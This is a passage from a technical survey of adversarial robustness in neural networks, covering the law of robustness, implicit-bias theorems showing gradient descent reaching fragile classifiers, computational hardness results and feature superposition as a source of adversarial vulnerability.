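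With unlimited weights, no finite grid of parameters comes close to every network, so the earlier counting argument fails. Shmalo solved this with a "rigidity lemma", which shows that a smooth function cannot conceal large coefficients. A ReLU unit contributes

α · max(0, u·x − t),

where u has length 1. This is zero on one side of the hyperplane u·x = t and rises with slope α on the other. The proof goes as follows:

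1. Combine all units that share a hyperplane, so that each hyperplane has one coefficient.
2. Pick a point on one hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Every other unit is linear near this point.
3. Cross the hyperplane there. The slope of the whole network jumps by exactly α.
4. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope lies between −L and L on both sides, so the jump is at most 2L.

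Hence |α| ≤ 2L. On a sphere, the bound has an extra factor that depends on t. Two units with huge opposite weights can have a small combined output, but it won't be smooth. For example, 10⁶ max(0, t) − 10⁶ max(0, t − 10⁻⁶) never exceeds 1, but it climbs from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 10⁻⁶, so its Lipschitz constant is 10⁶. Because the lemma bounds the coefficients, a finite grid of functions is enough, and the rest of the proof follows the earlier pattern.

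The bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes, so adding redundant units does not weaken it. When the points are well separated in high dimensions, 2n ReLU units are enough for a fit with a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

The lemma fails on a circle, where each "hyperplane" meets the data in just two points and the kinks can cancel. It also fails for a smooth activation s. As h shrinks, (s(t + h) − s(t))/h approaches the derivative of s, so the coefficients 1/h grow without limit while the output stays smooth. Shmalo has partial results for arbitrary Lipschitz activations in networks with one to three hidden units, but the general case is open.

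### Data without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry excludes some ordinary distributions, such as inputs with independent Laplace coordinates, because extreme values are too common. Peter replaced isoperimetry with exponential concentration, under which the probability of a deviation t falls like exp(−√d·t/L) instead of exp(−dt²/L²). This condition covers Laplace data and, with at most an extra logarithmic factor in c, all suitably scaled log-concave distributions.

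The original bound still holds with the same constant if Q is at most 61n, which allows at most about 16 parameters per training example. This is a severe restriction, because the law is meant to explain why a network would need thousands per example. For larger models, the bound weakens to order n√d/p, a rate that Bubeck and Sellke had already noted. Peter shows that some log-concave data reach this weaker rate, though the proof needs Q to exceed 2²⁸n.

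*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) assumes only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The values of a Lipschitz function may then vary by as much as L instead of L/√d, and the factor d disappears from the bound. The paper also proves a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. If n points fill a d-dimensional ball, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart, so fitting different noise at neighbouring points requires a slope of about n^(1/d).

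The table leaves out ε, logarithms and constants. Its last column gives the number of parameters below which each bound rules out a Lipschitz constant of order 1 on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072.

| Result | Inputs | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric | √(nd/p) | 154 million |
| Peter, large models | Exponentially concentrated | n√d/p | 2.8 million |
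| Wu and colleagues | Any in a bounded region | √(n/p) | 50,000 |
| Wu and colleagues, any model | Any in a bounded region | n^(1/d) | Not applicable |

For CIFAR-10 the last bound is only 1.004, or 1.7 if the effective dimension is 20. This bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. The figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 3,000, so the argument for very large networks depends heavily on how natural images are distributed.

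### Classification and robust test error

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier, because rescaling all the scores changes it but leaves the decision boundary where it was. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, used the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. They considered a finite class of eᵖ classifiers, with p at least n, and a classifier whose training error is lower by ε than the best true error rate in the class. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order

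(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

or of order √(log(1/ε)/d) if that is larger. With p close to n, the boundary is therefore only about 1/√d from a typical input, and an average distance of order 1 again needs about nd parameters. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances. The average can still hide individual images that lie very close to the boundary.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two through the gap between training loss and test loss under attack. If a model with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of at most σ² − ε, an attack of ℓ2 size ρ raises that error to at most

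(√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

The test error is at least σ², with or without an attack. If σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.16 and Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.16 and the test error is at least 0.25, so the gap between them is at least 0.09.

Without an attack, the same argument gives a gap of at least 0.16. The guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack grows, so the result does not explain why robust accuracy carries over to new images less well than ordinary accuracy. More and colleagues used the gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In general, this bound has order n^(1/d), the same as the bound of Wu and colleagues. If the analysis is restricted to functions with small loss, the bound also depends on ρ.

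### Large models that are still fragile

Having enough parameters for a smooth fit does not ensure that training will find one. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved this for random-feature models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the output weights. They measured sensitivity at a new input z as

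‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖,

which says how strongly the output responds, to first order, to a change that is a fixed fraction of the input's length. A robust model should keep this number constant as the data grow.

With k hidden units and n examples, the general law gives a lower bound on sensitivity of order √(nd/k), which tends to zero as k grows. But for most common activations, Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) however large k becomes. The proof requires n to be somewhat smaller than d^(3/2) and assumes that the trained model fits noisy labels exactly.

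A second model, the neural tangent kernel model, replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. If the activation is an even function such as t², the model's sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, so it can fall with size as the law allows. In simulations with t², sensitivity kept falling as the model grew. With tanh, which is not even, it levelled off about ten times higher, so the choice of activation can matter as much as the number of parameters.

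### How much data robust learning needs

A model can also have enough parameters but too few examples to be robust. According to Wu and colleagues, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018 that learning to classify two Gaussian classes robustly under ℓ∞ attacks can take about √d times as many examples as learning to classify them without attacks.

A small calculation shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can multiply each training example by its label and use the average as its weights. With only one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums over 10,000 coordinates. A new input from the class with mean 1 scores about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so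 the classifier is almost always right.

An attacker who may change every coordinate by 0.5 lowers that score by half the sum of the absolute weights. The noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum, so the score drops by about 20,300, far below zero. After ten examples, the weights are less noisy, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 7,500 and the classifier gets more than 99% of attacked inputs right. If the noise grows like d^(1/4), one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed under attack grows like √d.

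This model has only d parameters, so adding more would not help. The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues are also consistent with a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks far better on its training images than on new ones.

### Scaling laws and the best robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how model size and data together affect adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. For N parameters, D images and perfect image quality, they modelled the loss as

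A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where E is the loss that remains with unlimited scale. With good synthetic images, the most efficient use of extra computing power was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% under the same attack, about one point more than an earlier network with 267 million parameters that had used the same amount of training computation on fewer images. The smaller network has about half the 154 million parameters that the simple calculation suggests.

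This is consistent with the law of robustness, which concerns models that fit noisy labels with error below the noise level. In the runs behind the scaling laws, networks were generally trained on each synthetic image only once, so they had little chance to memorize individual labels. The results also do not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that reducing a very large training set may improve robustness.

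Later in 2024, MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the activations of an already trained network, raised the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28%. On ImageNet, where the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, it reached 62.12% with a Swin-L transformer of about 200 million parameters, far fewer than the billions that Bubeck and Sellke had suggested. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* still used networks of this kind as robust models in a comparison with human vision. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compared robust networks with conventional ones of the same or a similar architecture, found that adversarial training still substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

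The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. To find out why the limit was below 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

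Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed their original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different animal or vehicle. So a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and part of the measured error comes from these invalid images rather than from the network. The study was small, and some of the images were hard to recognize even before the attack. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so they explain only part of the shortfall.

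## Why gradient descent can miss a robust network that exists

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the same training data. Some of these networks may be robust and others fragile, but the ordinary training loss does not distinguish between them. The solution that training reaches depends on the starting weights and on how gradient descent changes them. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias. They usually credit this bias with helping large networks do well on new data, but since 2022 several theorems have shown that it can also lead training away from a robust network.

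### Small weights and distant boundaries

Most of the theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

whose answer is the sign of N(x). Let θ be the list of all the weights and biases. Doubling every number in θ multiplies N(x) by four but changes no answers, so only the direction of θ matters. The logistic loss on a correctly classified example shrinks as the score grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights while their direction settles.

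Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2019) and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky (2020) worked out where it settles. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that every training example must be on the correct side, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

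A stationary point can meet the first-order conditions for a minimum without being a minimum. Roughly, training favours networks that use small weights to give every example a score of at least 1. In a linear classifier, this puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples.

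*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the conflict with a simple dataset of 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions. The i-th example has the value 100 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and half of the examples belong to each class. Any two examples are about 141 apart. The table compares three networks that give every example a score of exactly 1 or −1. The first two come from the paper, and the third merges all the units of each class into one. The weight size listed for each network is the smallest that can be reached by shifting scale between its two layers.

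| Network | Weight size, ½‖θ‖² | Distance from an example to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a negative bias | 10,000 | 50 |
| One unit per example, no bias | 100 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 1.4 | 1 |

In the first network, the bias keeps each unit off except near its own example, so a small change to an input affects only one unit. The bias also makes the weights large. Without the bias, every example lies exactly at the threshold of every other example's unit, and a tiny change can switch on 5,000 units.

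### The theorem for nearly perpendicular examples

The general result of Vardi and colleagues assumes m training examples of length √d, with a fixed share of them in each class. The examples must be nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring its sign, then m may be at most

(d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Every network to which gradient flow can converge then has the same weakness. Moving any training example a distance of order √(d/m) flips its answer, and the direction is the same for all of them up to sign:

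z = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ, for some η > 0.

The attacker subtracts z from examples of class 1 and adds it to examples of class −1. Yet a network with at least m hidden units can fit the same data and withstand changes of order √d. If m grows in proportion to d, the length of the successful attack stays constant while the robust network's safe distance grows. If the examples point in random directions, the theorem covers at most about √d/log d of them, and the attack has length about d^(1/4).

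The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training succeeds. Its main limits are that it requires a small number of examples and covers only training examples. In simulations with random examples and labels, the same direction worked on datasets much larger than the theorem allows, with up to d^1.5 examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the length of the attack. But Vardi and colleagues trained these networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far past the normal stopping point.

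### Data in clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each cluster belongs to one class. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate.

Take d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class, exactly perpendicular centres and noise of 1 per coordinate. A simple classifier adds up the centres with their labels and uses

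w = (1/d) Σ y_q μ_q

as its weights. It works as follows:

1. For an input from cluster r, the centre μᵣ contributes yᵣ to the score w·x. The other centres contribute nothing because they are perpendicular to it.
2. The noise changes the score by about ‖w‖ = √(k/d) = 0.1, so inputs from the first class score close to 1 and inputs from the second close to −1. Errors are extremely rare.
3. An attacker moves an input of the first class by −Σ y_q μ_q / 100. This shifts it by only 1 along each of the 100 centres, a total distance of 10.
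4. Each of those shifts lowers the score by 0.01, and together they lower it from 1 to 0.

This is the arithmetic of the linear explanation, with clusters in place of pixels.

The robust alternative has one hidden unit per cluster, with weights 4μ_q/d and a bias of −2. On an input from cluster r, unit r receives about 4 − 2 = 2, and every other unit receives about −2. A change of length s can shift a unit's input by at most 0.04s, so switching off the right unit or switching on a wrong one takes a change of length about 50. The averaging classifier's boundary is five times closer, and the ratio of the two distances grows like √k.

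Frei and colleagues proved that trained two-layer networks resemble the fragile classifier. If there are at least k ln²(d) training examples and each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, every network that gradient flow can converge to classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but changing inputs by order √(d/k) in a single direction flips almost every answer. At a stationary point, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. They showed that all the clusters carry comparable total weight, so the network responds to changes along all k centres.

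Adding units does not help, so a network can have far more parameters than the law of robustness requires and still be fragile. The data do not cause this fragility either, because when the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate and withstands input changes of order √d.

The worked example shows the mechanism but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With noise of 1 per coordinate, the theorem requires d to exceed about 1.4 million even for two perpendicular clusters.

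### Feature averaging and finer labels

The stationary-point argument describes the end of an infinitely long training run. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent for a finite number of steps, on perpendicular clusters and with the output weights fixed. They found that every hidden unit of a class learns nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of that class's cluster centres, which they call feature averaging. Changes to the input of order √(d/k) then reduce the accuracy almost to zero.

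Li and colleagues address this by training the network to predict which cluster each example comes from, then adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. Each unit now learns a single centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant. The finer labels do not guarantee this robustness, because Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the original. It mixes each centre with the sum of the centres in its class. Gradient descent does not find that network, so its implicit bias helps here.

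The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. In simulations with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the units still averaged the cluster centres. Li and colleagues also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on the original ten labels distinguished the two groups more robustly than networks trained on only the two group labels. The same was true for distinguishing odd from even MNIST digits.

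Finer labels may therefore help on real images, but their benefit is limited. Conventional CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten labels and are still fragile. Each class could contain its own clusters, such as different poses or backgrounds, that the network averages. Nobody has labels for these clusters or knows whether they are close to perpendicular.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

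*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes a second mechanism, which doesn't require clusters. It assumes that all the data lie in a linear subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, so they never vary in the other ℓ directions. Each training example changes a hidden unit's weights by a multiple of that example, so the change stays inside the subspace. In the other ℓ directions, the weights keep their random starting values throughout training.

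These leftover weights have no effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can use them. If k of the m hidden units respond to an input, the network's gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with standard starting weights. For CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those directions and half the units responded, the bound would be about 0.48. A step of length 2 could then change the score by about 1 if the gradient stayed constant, while an image with values of around 1 has a length of 55.

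A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues prove that a small perturbation does flip the network's output, and that one direction works for every input in the subspace, but their proof needs ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For the CIFAR-10 figures, that allows at most eight hidden units. They regard this restriction as a limitation of the proof. The result supports the dimpled-manifold account for flat manifolds, and they leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

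A simple way to reduce this weakness is to start with smaller weights, which leave less for the attacker to use. ℓ2 regularization also helps, because it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the decision boundary farther from the digits in directions outside the subspace, but made almost no difference in directions within it.

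With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common values for CIFAR-10, 78,000 steps would shrink the leftover weights to 2% of their starting size. Networks trained with such settings are still easy to fool, which suggests that leftover weights are not the main reason. Real images also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training changes every weight at least a little.

### Activations that separate the clusters

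The clustered data that defeat ReLU networks can also produce robust ones if the hidden units are different. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU unit with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For p = 1 this is the usual unit. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the usual output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. The unit therefore responds weakly unless x points in nearly the same direction as w.

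The change matters most early in training, when the weights are small and mainly change direction rather than size. With p = 1, every cluster centre that activates a unit pulls on it equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 3, each pull is proportional to the squared cosine. If a unit has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with two centres of the same class, the first pulls nine times as hard and the unit turns towards it.

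Min and Vidal scale the data so that the K cluster centres have length 1. A network that averages the centres fails under changes slightly longer than 1/√K, or about 0.32 for ten clusters. A network that learns each centre separately withstands changes up to nearly √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Min and Vidal conjectured that ReLU networks learn the averages and that networks with p ≥ 3 learn the separate centres. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU part in a slightly different setting.

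*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) later proved the positive half for Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), the same kind of clustered data. No classifier can reliably withstand changes of length √2/2, because two perpendicular centres of length 1 are only √2 apart. For p > 2, gradient flow learns a network that comes close to that limit without training on adversarial examples. The theorem assumes little noise, equally many examples per cluster, small starting weights balanced between the layers, and a squared loss. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, while ReLU networks with two or four layers, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all much less robust.

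In the 2024 paper, larger p also made networks more robust at telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. The theorems do show that the fragility comes from a combination of data, architecture and training method, and that changing one of them can remove it.

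### How slowly training reaches the robust solution

Even when the implicit bias points to the most robust network, gradient descent may take too long to get there. In March 2026, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and 1, from opposite classes. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient flow converges to it, and so does gradient descent. After t steps of gradient descent the boundary is at

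x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only like ln(t), because each step shrinks with the loss as the scores rise. The boundary's error therefore shrinks like 1/ln(t).

In their simulations, the constant was at least 1 in more than a tenth of the successful runs. If it is 1, bringing the boundary to within 0.01 of the optimum requires a denominator of 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps at their step size of 0.05. Getting within 0.1 takes roughly 440,000 steps. Gradient descent can therefore achieve most of the possible robustness but not the last few per cent, at least in this tiny example. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because the same dynamics can arise in parts of them.

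Slow convergence also weakens the negative theorems as evidence about real training. The theorems of Vardi and Frei describe the limit of training, and a real run may stop long before it gets close to that limit. Li and colleagues' finite-time result is stronger evidence in this respect, but it requires much stricter conditions on the data.

### When finding a robust classifier is computationally hard

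A different training method might avoid all these failures, but for some tasks no efficient method can find a robust classifier. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn proved a result of this kind in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They showed that, for a broad set of tasks, a robust classifier can be learned from relatively few examples if one exists and computing time is unlimited. They also constructed a task that a linear classifier learns easily but not robustly, and for which robust learning takes exponential effort.

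The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent on large samples nearly fits this description, since a gradient is an average over examples. A method that uses the exact values of individual examples could in principle do better than the bound allows.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, removed that restriction by relying on cryptography. A simplified version of their idea uses inputs with three parts:

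- a random string r, stored with enough redundancy to correct small changes;
- the label, scrambled with a bit F(r) and stored with the same redundancy, where F is a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key;
- the label again, in plain view in a single coordinate.

A learner can classify every ordinary input correctly by reading the last coordinate, but an attacker can change that coordinate. A fast classifier that contains the key is robust, because it can correct the changes to the first two parts, compute F(r) and unscramble the label. But an efficient learner that did better than guessing under attack could be used to tell F from a random function, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

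The theorems in the previous subsections concern particular networks and training methods, but this one shows that no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for its task. We can infer little about photographs from it, because the task was designed to hide its robust pattern. Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task where a robust classifier exists but can't be learned efficiently yields a one-way function, the basic building block of cryptography. If recognizing animals were such a task, pictures of animals could supply the hard problems that encryption depends on, which would be surprising, though nothing rules it out.

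Adversarial training provides more direct evidence. It uses ordinary gradient descent on a loss that penalizes errors on adversarial examples, and it has raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual ℓ∞ attack from about 0% to 75%. An efficient method can therefore achieve much of the robustness that people show on these images. The hardness theorems could apply at most to the remaining gap.

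## Features that share directions inside a network

A network's fragility may also come from how its hidden layers store information. In a common picture, each feature of the input, such as the presence of a dog's ear, has its own direction, and a layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a change in one feature then changes the values read for others. Researchers call this way of storing features "superposition" and the resulting effect of one feature on another "interference".

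### How a small layer stores many features

Superposition can work because most features are absent from most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the simplest case, two features stored in one dimension. Suppose the layer holds the first feature minus the second. If only one is present, the sign shows which, and a ReLU unit for each sign recovers its value. This fails only when both are present, which is rare if the features are sparse. A purely linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

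Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Their network squeezes a list of features x into a smaller layer and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on S. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At S = 0.8 it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

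Suppose the five directions form a regular pentagon and each has length 1. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the five readings before the bias are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The interference therefore does little harm on ordinary inputs.

An attacker can bring it back, because each input affects the reading of feature 1 in proportion to the same five numbers. A change of length 0.1 to input 1 alone moves that reading by 0.1, but a change of the same length spread over all five inputs in proportion to these numbers moves it by 0.158. For n unit directions spread evenly over m dimensions, this amplification is √(n/m), so the squared error an attack can cause is proportional to n/m, the number of features per dimension.

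Measurements by Elhage and colleagues fit this. They attacked their networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input length, and vulnerability rose more than threefold as the features became sparser and the network packed them more tightly. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove the weakness, because superposition is the best solution for this task even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training with attacks of 80% of the input length. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks.

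### An attack on a pentagon

The same pentagon can serve as a classifier. Each of five inputs is the evidence for one class, so the right answer is the class with the largest input. The network multiplies each input by its direction, v₁ to v₅, and adds the results to get h. Its score for class c is v_c·h. If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, class 1 scores 1 and its neighbour, class 2, scores 0.31, a lead of 0.69.

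Raising input i by one unit changes the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by vᵢ·(v₂ − v₁):

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on class 2's score minus class 1's | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |

Inputs 3 and 5 have nothing to do with either class, yet they have the largest effects. Direction 3 lies next to direction 2 and far from direction 1, and direction 5 is the reverse. The most efficient ℓ2 attack changes each input in proportion to its effect. The five effects have a combined length of 1.86, so the smallest change that closes the lead has length 0.69/1.86 ≈ 0.37. It turns the input into

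(0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22).

The first value is still by far the largest, so the right answer is class 1, but the network's scores for classes 1 and 2 are tied, and any further change in the same direction produces class 2. The two unrelated inputs account for 72% of the reduction in the gap between the scores. If inputs cannot go below zero, the attacker leaves input 5 unchanged and needs a total change of about 0.47.

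With five dimensions, the network could store the classes at right angles. Class 1 would then lead by 1, only inputs 1 and 2 would affect the comparison, and the smallest successful change would have length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. That change would make the first two inputs equal, which is also the point where the right answer changes, so this network would have no adversarial examples.

### The bottleneck experiments

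Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a larger version of this task. Each of k classes has several inputs, and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear encoder W_e compresses the inputs into m dimensions, and a linear decoder with one row w_c per class computes the scores. The ℓ2 change that most increases class t's score relative to class s's is

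δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

This follows because the change δ shifts the difference between the two scores by δ·W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). For a fixed length of δ, this dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

PGD found nearly the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between its successful attacks and the formula's direction, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, the similarity was 0. With 90 classes, it was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from the network's scores and 0.55 for a random search.

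The formula and PGD should agree whether or not the directions overlap. The formula is the gradient of the score difference, PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network this gradient is constant. Once we know the overlaps, the formula shows which inputs an attack will use, but it cannot show that the overlaps cause the vulnerability.

Experiments that changed the amount of superposition are better evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With two dimensions and an attack of length 0.2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Adding classes also makes the task harder, which may be why robust accuracy without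 superposition was lower for five classes than for two. But that difference is small compared with the fall as the directions get closer together. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change its inputs.

### The same features in a different order

Superposition also suggests a reason attacks transfer. Rotating the whole pentagon changes every weight in the network but none of the overlaps, so the best attack stays the same. Rearranging the classes can change which attacks work. If a second network places them around the pentagon in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, it packs its features just as tightly, but the change computed above has no effect on it because the five inputs' pushes on the hidden layer cancel exactly.

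Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the training data determine how features are arranged. They trained networks from different random starting weights in three conditions: with independent inputs, with classes paired so that both tend to appear together, and with classes placed on a ring so that neighbours tend to appear together. They compared how the same classes overlapped in different networks, then tested attacks made on one network against another.

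| Relation between the classes' inputs | Similarity of overlaps (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Correlated data thus reduce the number of good ways a network can arrange its features, and networks that learn the same arrangement share adversarial examples. The experiment does not show how much of the transfer between image classifiers has this cause. Attacks on other internal representations of those classifiers provide separate evidence, but the features in those representations are not known in advance.

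### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores. They made two lists for each successful attack. The first, computed from the final weights alone, shows how much each class's direction overlaps with the difference between the target and original classes' directions. The second, estimated from gradients with respect to the pixels, shows how much the perturbation changed each class's score. They left out the original and target classes because those would have matched automatically.

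On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. A ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional bottleneck had a similar correlation, 0.80, and classified 94.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the pattern does not depend on the classifier being inaccurate.

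Part of this correlation follows from the network's design. Because the last layer is linear and its input has two dimensions, the ten scores can change in only two independent ways. A change that moves the image from "truck" to "car" therefore also moves the other eight scores, in a pattern that the final weights largely fix. The result shows that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but not that they make the attack possible.

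The learned arrangements were similar across training runs, with related classes such as cat and dog close together. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. A shared arrangement of classes in the last layer therefore cannot explain why attacks transfer between these networks.

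They also trained transformers without a bottleneck but with increasingly strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights. As the decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An ordinary training setting can therefore produce the same pattern as an inserted bottleneck. In this experiment, they measured the structure of attacks but not how often the attacks succeeded.

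### Superposition as the main cause

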